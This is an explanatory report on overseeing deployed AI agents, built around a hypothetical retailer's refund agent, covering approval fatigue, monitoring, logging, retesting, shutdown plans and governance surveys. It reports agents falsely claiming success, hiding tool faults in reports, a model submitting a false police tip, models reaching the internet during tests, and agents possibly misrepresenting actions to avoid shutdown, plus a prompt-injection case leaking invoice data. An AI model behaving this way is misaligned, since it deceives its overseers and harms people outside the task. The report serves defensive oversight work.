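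Lasting loss of skill is the least certain part of the argument. The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study that compared procedures from the three months before clinics introduced AI with procedures from the three months after. All 1,443 were performed without AI, by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas unaided, but the mix of patients or the season could also explain some of the drop. The software also isn't an agent, because it only highlights possible growths. The evidence on agents is mostly personal accounts. In preliminary interviews by Dissanayake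 and colleagues, for example, one participant said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk, though they don't show that it has happened. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired reviewers could teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The programming study offers some support to both sides. People improved after they saw their results, but frequent use of agents didn't help by itself. If this holds more widely, reviewers may learn much more from finding out what they missed than from doing more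 reviews.

### What a 97% approval rate proves

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve almost everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93% in March 2026. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If 2% of the retailer's prepared refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. A reviewer who catches half the errors approves 99%, and one who never looks approves 100%. These rates are so close that the retailer would have to know which approved refunds were wrong to tell the reviewers apart.

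Some Claude Code users appear to approve requests out of habit. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. This may mean people think harder about plans, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic then directly measured how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

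This is strong evidence that approving dozens of requests in a row can make people miss dangerous ones. The figures may not carry over to other work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these requests with an automated check. Refund reviewers may also do better because they see the kind of case they know best. But if the retailer's reviewers did no better than the testers, they would catch about 10 of the 72 wrong refunds, which would save £2,000 a month, less than the £2,400 the approvals cost.

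### Asking less often and showing more

The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each request using up some of it, and finds that a system that asks about 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five. This result comes from a simulation, but it fits how people use Claude Code. 62% of users have at some point either used a mode that skips all permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Asking too often can therefore leave a company with no human approval at all.

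The timing of an approval request matters too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more mistakes that way. Drawing on their own interviews and survey of software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns what to allow from past approvals, because someone who has approved the same request 20 times may just be tired of being asked.

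Showing people what an action will do also helps, and researchers have tested this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

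The researchers split 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
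| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganised that information, may have helped too, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the improvement from this step was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The single statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

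Better screens also made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests: 17 of 120 with the last screen. At that rate, the retailer's employees would turn down about 500 honest customers a month to stop some of the 72 wrong refunds. Real reviewers would probably refuse far fewer legitimate requests, because they wouldn't expect half of all requests to be bad, but they might catch fewer errors for the same reason. The retailer has to measure both how many legitimate requests its reviewers refuse and how many errors they catch.

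For a £180 refund on a coffee machine, the approval screen might read: "This pays £180 to the original card. The customer received a free replacement for this machine on 3 March." Software should write this text from the order records, because a manipulated agent could describe its own action misleadingly. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind expects attackers to use harmless-looking summaries and to deliberately wear reviewers down with requests. The approval should cover only that amount and card, so that any later change sends the refund back to the employee for a new approval.

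### Planted errors, rotation and practice

The retailer can measure its catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. Suppose the retailer adds 100 wrong refunds a month to the queue, and its payment software blocks them even if an employee approves them. Checking them takes a little over three hours and costs about £67. If reviewers catch 50, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

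With four reviewers, each would see only 25 planted errors, and a reviewer who caught 50% of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The results are therefore better for judging the process than for ranking employees. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start aiming for a good score rather than a good review. The retailer should tell its staff that it plants errors and what it does with the results.

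It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. Participants caught a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional planted error wouldn't keep people alert for long. Showing participants what they had missed may have helped more, since their results improved in the second round. But they had also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

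Mitchell and colleagues also recommend giving reviewers breaks and moving them between tasks. They base this on research into attention in other kinds of work, and I know of no trial with people who review AI agents.

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test makes the advice plausible, although people with longer sessions may have differed in other ways. The retailer has about 120 approvals a day, which would take one employee four hours. Three employees could each do 40 in 80 minutes and spend the rest of the day on other work.

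To help preserve employees' skill, the retailer could hide the agent's recommendation on one claim in 20 and have the employee decide alone. If each of these 180 claims a month takes five minutes instead of two, the practice adds nine hours of work, which costs £180. It would also show where employees disagree with the agent when they haven't seen its recommendation. The colonoscopy result is a reason to try this, but it doesn't show that occasional practice prevents the loss of skill.

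A related technique is to have employees record their own decision before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which interventions of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI advice, though people tended to dislike using them. The experiments did not test agents that take actions.

### Leaving some decisions to software

Software can do some of the reviewers' checks. The retailer's payment software already limits refunds to one per item and sends them only to the original card, as reliably on the hundredth request of the day as on the first. Employees who know this can spend their two minutes on the photograph and the customer's story.

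How well limits work depends on the person who writes them. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own policies in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach by the agent than either alternative. A payment cap is much simpler than a policy for a whole day's work, but the retailer should still test its rules as carefully as it tests the agent.

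Automated review can cover cases that fixed rules miss. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. A second check by a tired person may therefore add much less protection than expected.

Results on real mistakes are weaker. In March, an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a piece of work, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic still advises people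 to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of automated check, which tracks where each file came from and compares the agent's action with the user's instructions. It cut the number of harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 hostile runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With the check, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. But the check needs complete records. When some were missing and it blocked anything it couldn't verify, only 77% of legitimate runs finished. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person and telling that person what evidence is missing.

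The retailer could do the same with its 3,600 refunds. Suppose its fixed escalation triggers flag 900 of them, including 54 of the 72 that contain errors. Employees could spend six minutes on each flagged refund and still need only 90 hours. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 80%, they stop 43 errors, and 29 get through instead of 36.

The other 2,700 refunds would then go out without approval, which changes the agent's autonomy tier and requires new tests. The retailer should make this change only if it has confirmed, using planted errors, that the longer checks work. It should also have employees review a random 5% of the unflagged refunds afterwards, which takes another 13 or 14 hours a month. Without that sample, nobody would find out if the software had stopped flagging the right cases.

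## Running, changing and stopping the agent

The retailer's test results describe one version of the agent in the weeks before release. Once the agent is live, fraudsters learn what works, the payment company updates its software and the model developer retires old models. The retailer therefore needs records that show what the agent did, and a quick way to stop it when those records show a problem.

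### What to record about each refund

If the retailer pays twice for the cracked kettle, someone will have to work out why, and the two payments alone won't explain it. Pan and colleagues recommend a log that links each task to the system's configuration, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions the software checked, any human intervention and the final effects. For the £32 refund, that might mean:

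| Record | In the kettle case | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's email and the order data, exactly as the model received them | Whether false or hostile text led to the payment |
| Tool calls and results | A refund request, the reply "pending", then a second request | Whether the agent misread a result |
| Permission checks | The rule that allowed each payment, and the customer it was for | Whether someone used the agent's authority to get something they couldn't request themselves |
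| Approvals | None for this amount; otherwise the employee's name and what the screen showed | What the approver knew |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools, filters and actual settings that day | Whether a recent change caused the fault |
| Outcome | Two payments of £32 and one reply to the customer | What the retailer has to put right |

The log can include the model's own account of its reasoning, but the payment software's record is better evidence, as the Replit case showed.

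Software outside the agent should write the agent's log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to give agents no write access to logs and to hold any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also warn that agents' logs can become huge and repetitive, which makes them hard to search.

Even a complete log can look normal during misuse, as it did in the agencies' procurement example. Many detection tools flag departures from an account's usual behaviour, but the procurement agent's account made payments every day. The log is more useful if it also records who or what prompted each action. An investigator could then see that 60 of this week's payments began with a minor tool that had never prompted a payment before.

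### Watching the agent at work

Monitoring starts with the company's register of agents, because nobody monitors an agent that isn't on it. To find unregistered agents, the retailer can go through the credentials used to call its payment system last month and ask who owns each one.

Next, someone has to check a sample of finished work, since test results may not carry over to live use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar live situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that agents behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The retailer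 can only find out whether its own tests make the agent look better or worse than it is by checking real refunds.

Rechecking 100 small refunds a week takes five hours and costs £100. If a fault affects one refund in 20, the first week's sample will almost certainly include an example. If it affects one in 1,000, each week's sample has about a 10% chance of including one, so the retailer would wait about ten weeks on average to find one. The retailer should therefore also check some refunds that it has reason to suspect, such as repeat claims. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so the retailer can't rely on complaints to reveal overpayments.

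Alarms on rates and totals catch large faults much sooner. On a normal day the agent pays about 533 small refunds averaging £25. Suppose a bad update makes it pay £50, its maximum, on every request. It would then pay out about £27,000 a day, and in the worst case the retailer owes none of that. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the first day looks like this:

| Safeguard | Paid out on the first day | Saved |
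|---|---|---|
| None | £26,650 | – |
| Daily cap of £20,000 | £20,000 | £6,650 |
| Alarm that pauses payments after one hour | £1,110 | £25,540 |

The alarm could track the average payment. If individual refunds typically differ from £25 by about £13, the average of an hour's 22 refunds will rarely differ from £25 by more than £6 by chance, so an average above £40 almost certainly means a fault. The alarm saves this much only if it pauses payments automatically. If it emails a manager at 1 a.m. and the manager reads the message at 9 a.m., the delay costs another £8,900.

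The cap works better against a sudden burst of fraudulent claims, which could reach £20,000 well before an hourly alarm goes off. Reaching the cap should also trigger an alarm. Otherwise a lasting fault could cost £20,000 every day.

Pan and colleagues suggest matching the response to the severity of the risk. The mildest response is extra logging, followed by pausing to ask for human confirmation, and then blocking the action or isolating the system. The retailer might add logging when the average passes £32 and pause payments when it reaches £40. It can judge the alarms by how many serious errors they miss, how often they go off when nothing is wrong, and how long the retailer takes to detect and contain a fault.

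Companies have few established methods for monitoring AI after release. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, practitioners repeatedly ask for guidance on how to do it. A summary by iason lists scattered logs and the difficulty of collecting reliable correct answers among the obstacles. The retailer has the second problem too, because it can't count wrong refunds until someone identifies them.

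### Failures without an error message

When a tool crashes, it usually returns an error message, which monitoring software can count. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a harder case, the silent failure, in which the agent leaves a task incomplete but produces no error and takes no longer than usual.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that told a customer it had refunded $686, although the database had no record of the refund. On a set of tasks involving everyday apps, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. They were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after little investigation. This is a concern for a retailer whose agent mostly handles simple claims. Using a second model to check the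 agent's work is a weak safeguard, because models acting as judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success.

False reports also occur in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. The same rate among small refunds would mean 320 false reports a month, but refunds are simpler than programming, so the rate may be quite different.

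Agents are also poor at noticing when their tools fail quietly. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested this by injecting several kinds of fault into agents' tools. The detection rate was 32 percentage points lower for the fault that came without an error message, and agents missed it in 41% of trials. Sometimes they smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. Models that reason at length before acting detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often overall than their simpler counterparts, although they changed their plans more often.

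Comparing records from different sources catches many of these failures. Each night, the retailer's software could match what the agent told customers against the payment company's ledger and the order database. A promised refund with no payment, or two payments for one kettle, would show up the next morning. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a faster version, in which software checks each tool's result against a written statement of what the result should be and offers the agent ways to recover. This helped models from three developers, mainly when the fault would have kept them from completing the task. The software can't detect a fault that the written statement doesn't cover.

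People still have to read some of the output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines every incident over eight weeks in one live agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, though they stopped 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the system's output. The longest-lasting failures came from interactions between simple parts that each worked correctly, much like the retailer's double refund. The paper covers only one system, so the 87% may not apply elsewhere.

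### Seventy-two days to find a false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder. During an automated test, the model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Its instructions barred it from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

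Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

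The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each agency.

The evidence was in Anthropic's logs for all 72 days. The model submitted a form and the website accepted it, so an alarm for technical errors would not have gone off. An alarm for the type of action, such as sending any form to an outside organisation, might have caught it the same night. The tip did little harm because the website treated it as spam, not because of Anthropic's monitoring. Most companies have far less expertise in monitoring models than Anthropic, so they shouldn't assume they would notice sooner.

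Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for models that try to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

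Companies can also search old records to find out whether a fault has happened before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched 481 million records of past sessions for separate, more serious incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them, so a log that recorded only the intended settings would have been wrong. Similarly, a retailer that finds one double refund should search all its past refunds for the word "pending" followed by a second payment.

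### Correcting faults and retesting after changes

Once the retailer has found and corrected the cause, it needs to check that the fault has become rarer. Pan and colleagues recommend a standard engineering routine for this, in which a company records each failure, finds its cause, corrects it and compares failure rates before and after.

The comparison needs a count of how much work the agent did. If the retailer had 12 wrong refunds in December and eight in January, it may have handled fewer claims in January. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with 479 occasions when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads. The companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. The researchers also couldn't distinguish a slight apparent fall in Waymo's rate from no change once they allowed for how unevenly the events were spread. The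 retailer's errors will probably cluster too, because one cause can make many refunds wrong.

A correction is itself a change to the deployment, and any change can undo earlier test results. A new model version may interpret the refund policy differently. A payment tool that used to return "sent" may start returning "pending". A new credential may open records that the old one couldn't, and a new data source may contain an out-of-date returns policy. Pan and colleagues want companies to document every change and retest the affected parts, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold (an assurance report on it can expire for the same reason). They don't say how much to retest, but the retailer could use this rule:

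| Retesting | When it applies | Examples | What to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The change replaces the model, or lets the agent do or reach something new | A new model version, a tool that edits customer records, a credential with wider access, a limit of £80 instead of £50 | The whole release test, about 5,400 runs |
| Partial | The change affects part of what the model reads, an existing tool or a guardrail | Reworded instructions, a new returns policy, a different reply from the payment tool | The tests for that part, plus 200 fixed requests |
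| None | The change affects neither what the model reads nor what the agent can do | A replacement key with identical access, a new name on the alarm rota | Record the change and confirm that one refund works |

If the team can't tell which row a change belongs in, it should choose the higher one.

The 200 fixed requests should include several for each type of claim, since a random sample could miss the rarer types. Running the whole set every night also helps reveal changes a supplier made without telling anyone. If the agent usually gets 196 right and one night gets 180, something has probably changed.

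Passing a retest doesn't mean that the new version should take over all the work at once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases and keeping a way to return to a version that behaved well. The retailer could send 5% of small refunds, about 27 a day, to the new version and the rest to the old one. If the retailer goes back to the old version, it also has to restore the agent's memory, because the new version may have written misleading notes there that the old one would read. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the retailer can only go back to having employees decide refunds.

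### A plan for stopping

Many companies don't know how quickly they could stop an AI system. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. Its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. In a preview of the poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA's *The AI security gap* adds that only 12% had a documented process that their organisation tested regularly. In Europe, according to ISACA, 59% didn't know how quickly they could stop a system.

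The poll asked about AI systems in general, not agents, and ISACA sells training in AI risk. Some respondents who didn't know of a plan may also work for companies that have one. But colleagues would call these respondents during an incident, and a plan they haven't heard of is unlikely to work well.

The retailer's plan should first specify who may stop the agent. Anyone on the refund team or on call should be able to pause payments without asking a manager, because an unnecessary one-hour pause delays about 22 refunds, while an hour's delay in pausing during the £50 fault costs £1,110. Restarting should require a named manager who has seen the cause and the retest results.

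The payment software should enforce the pause by refusing every request from the agent. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, as the deleted Replit database showed. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Whoever pauses the agent should preserve its logs and memory for the investigation.

A sudden stop leaves work half finished. The agent may have promised refunds it never sent, and sent others that the payment company hasn't confirmed. If employees restart these cases without checking them, they will pay some customers twice. The software should list every open case, and an employee should check each one against the payment company's ledger before paying anything.

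The plan should also note what the retailer can undo. The retailer can restore an altered customer record from a backup and correct a misleading email, but it can't take back a customer's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger, and it will struggle to recover money. However, it could hold each refund for an hour before sending it. Few customers would notice, because card refunds often take days to arrive. Combined with the one-hour alarm, the hold would let the retailer cancel nearly all the £50 payments before the money left. The agencies similarly advise companies to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

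Refund requests will keep arriving while the agent is off. Checking 533 a day by hand at three minutes each takes about 27 hours, which is a day's work for about four full-time employees. If the retailer can spare only two, working seven hours each, they will handle 280 a day, and after three days about 760 customers will be waiting. The retailer should decide in advance which employees it can borrow from other teams, which requests they will handle first and what it will tell the customers who have to wait.

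The company should then rehearse the plan a few times a year, including once at a weekend. In each rehearsal, someone pauses the agent without warning, times how long a test payment takes to fail, and works through the list of open cases. A rehearsal may show that only one person can switch off payments and that this person is on holiday.

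## How far safeguards lag behind adoption

A retailer that did everything described so far would know what its agent is allowed to do, how often it goes wrong and how to stop it. Few companies seem to know all this, although nobody has inspected a representative sample. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which managers describe their own organisations, and firms that sell AI services or security software paid for many of these surveys.

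### What managers report

The surveys consistently show that safeguards lag behind adoption. In IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), 77% of technology chiefs said AI adoption was outpacing governance, the rules and arrangements a company uses to control its AI. In a survey released in March, EY (2026) found that 78% of leaders at US technology companies held a similar view. Deloitte found that 21% of organisations had a mature governance model for agents. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), only about 30% of organisations reached the third of four levels on controls for agents.

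Later surveys asked about more specific problems. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). In September, EY (2026) released a second survey, of large US companies. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) highlights the finding that 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 managers by the research company Vanson Bourne. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a third EY survey, from December.

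| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they reported | Who ran or paid for it, and what it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all involved in their organisation's AI work; published January 2026 | 21% have a mature governance model for agents | Deloitte: consulting and audit |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations; December 2025 to January 2026 | About 30% reach level three or higher on controls for agents | McKinsey: consulting |
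| EY, March | 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees; 30 January to 17 February 2026 | 78% say adoption is outpacing their ability to manage the risks | EY: consulting and assurance |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 2,000 technology chiefs in 33 countries and territories; first quarter of 2026 | 77% say adoption is outpacing governance | IBM: AI software and consulting |
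| EMA, in Mascellino | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations already deploying or evaluating agents; published August 2026 | 65% have had an agent act outside its intended scope | Cequence: security software for agents |
| EY, September, in Neely | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 26% cannot detect unauthorised agents | EY: consulting and assurance |
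| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue over $500 million; published November 2026 | 87% need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | No sponsor named, but the head of Avanade, a consultancy, comments on the results |
| EY, December, in EconoTimes | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | 6% can monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents | EY: consulting and assurance |

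The surveys' wording matters more than their sample sizes. For Deloitte, mature governance includes clear limits on what agents decide alone, real-time monitoring and complete audit trails. A retailer with a firm payment cap and a nightly comparison of records, but no real-time monitoring, could well be counted among the 80% without mature governance. Only 11% of IBM's technology chiefs felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy in the next year, but a careful executive would hesitate to claim complete preparation.

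EY's March survey also reports that 85% of technology companies put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". The speed option included managing risks as the technology evolves in real use. The retailer, which tests its agent and then tries it on 5% of small refunds, would probably choose that option too.

Some of the surveys are not really about agents. Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which typically follows fixed rules. For each kind, between 54% and 59% of managers said their systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval, but payroll software has done that for decades. EY's March release defines "autonomous AI" as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level. The agents that companies use for tasks such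 as issuing refunds don't meet that definition.

### Policies are common and working controls are rare

The more a survey asks about controls that actually operate, the fewer companies have them:

| What the organisation has | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A formal AI governance policy | 98% | EY, September |
| A separate identity for every agent, which it enforces | 54.5% | EMA |
| A reliable list of its agents | About 53% | EMA |
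| A check on whether an agent is authorised at the moment it acts | 34% | EMA |
| Least privilege for agents | 33% | EMA |
| Automatic detection and containment of out-of-scope actions within minutes | 32% | EMA |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% | EY, December |

The rows come from three different samples, so small differences between them mean little, but the fall from 98% to about a third is too large to be explained by differences between the samples. One reason for the fall is inconsistent enforcement. Another 32% of EMA's respondents required a separate identity for each agent but didn't always enforce the rule.

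Respondents may also overestimate their safeguards. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, though only a third gave agents least-privilege access. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* says the other two-thirds rely on broad standing permissions that they review periodically, rarely or never. The 94% includes people who were only somewhat confident, which explains part of the gap. But 46% said they couldn't easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, and without that record it is hard to know which permissions the agent has used.

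A customer or insurer who relied on public documents would usually find little about how a company's controls work once an agent is running. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation study in which only 12.4% of companies reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees their AI systems. The study draws on what companies disclose, so some may have such a policy without publishing it.

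In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of 950 senior leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That figure includes people with moderate confidence, and Grant Thornton is an audit firm. Among the companies in EY's September survey that put agents and other AI through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, according to Neely. Companies may choose to review the deployments they already worry about, so problems could be less common in other deployments.

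### Why adoption figures disagree

Estimates of how many companies use agents vary far more than estimates of how well companies govern them. EY's September survey found that 91% were piloting or deploying agents. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey for the software company SAS in which nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said agents played some part in decisions at their organisation. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) reports much lower adoption among large US service companies, at 4.3% in August 2025 and 25% that November.

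Part of the difference comes from how "agent" is defined. IBM counts only systems that can carry out multi-step actions with limited human intervention. A survey that lets respondents decide what the term means will also count chatbots. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) says three-quarters of enterprise leaders report adopting agents, but only a small minority run them in meaningful production "beyond 'agentish' chatbots".

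Pilots account for much of the rest. During its trial on 5% of small refunds, the retailer's agent would handle about 27 requests a day. EY would count the retailer among the 91%, and SAS probably would too. It would not be among the 46% of EMA's respondents who were scaling agents across several departments, and Forrester might not regard 27 requests a day as meaningful production. In the EMA survey, about 30% of agent pilots had been put on hold indefinitely or formally ended.

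Survey results also depend on who answers. EMA surveyed only organisations that were already deploying or evaluating agents, so its 46% can't be generalised to all companies. PYMNTS asked 60 chief product officers in November and then split them by sector. One company in 23 gives 4.3%, and four in 13 give 30.8%, its November figure for technology companies. With groups that small, a few different respondents could produce an apparent fivefold rise in adoption.

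The safest conclusion is that most large companies have tried agents and far fewer depend on them. For judging safeguards, a more useful figure is the 41% of organisations in EY's December survey where agents can make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had EY's full set of controls, so at least 35% gave agents this authority without the full set. EY's test covers most or all of an organisation's agents, so some of these organisations may have good controls on the agents that make the decisions and poor ones on the rest.

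### From 8% to 98% with an incident

If safeguards really lag, accidents should follow, but the surveys can't agree on how common they are:

- McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations had reported AI-related incidents, roughly the same as the year before.
- EY's September survey found 36% with an AI incident that had material negative effects.
- Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found 47% with a security incident involving an agent in the past year.
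- EMA found 65% with an agent that had acted out of scope.
- Economist Enterprise (2026) found 98% with a disruptive incident related to agents, in a study that the data security company Rubrik supported.

TechInformed breaks the EMA figure down into 29% who reported a measurable impact and 36% who reported a near miss that someone or something caught in time. A near miss can mean that a safeguard worked. If the retailer's agent tries to pay £60 and the payment software refuses, the agent has acted outside its boundary without causing any loss.

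The share of companies reporting "at least one incident" also rises with the number of agents they run. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year. A company with 100 agents would then have a 63% chance of at least one, even with the same safeguards as a company with a single agent. Large companies have many more than 100. IBM's respondents expect to run 1,661 agents on average by 2027, 38% more than now, which implies about 1,200 today. Fierce Network reports from the same study that companies had an average of 54 agent incidents in 2025, 17% of them severe. That is about nine severe incidents per company, or fewer than one for every hundred agents.

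A low figure isn't necessarily good news either, because companies can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its own logs, so a survey in August would have missed it. McKinsey's stable 8% is mildly reassuring because it compares two years of the same survey, but it could also mean that use grew while companies missed a larger share of incidents. Respondents who had experienced incidents rated their organisation's response worse than in the previous year.

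### Fewer companies plan to remove the reviewer

Surveys that repeat the same question can show a change even when the percentages themselves are doubtful. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks companies whether they let AI agents change live software or systems based on automated tests, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of companies with autonomous agents allowed this or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

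The 56% includes both current practice and plans. In August, 32% already allowed such changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards allowing them.

The August survey had 140 respondents, all VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to take part. Because 16% of them had no autonomous agents, the 56% is based on about 118 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A fall of 19 points in a month is probably too large to be chance alone, but different people responded each month, and more of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI. Plumb points out that the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%.

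Use of OpenAI's testing tools appeared to rise from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so August's respondents were probably also a different sort of company. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published on 23 July, reported 66% for 157 companies. Its base may differ, but the figure is another reason to doubt that the true share dropped by a quarter in four weeks.

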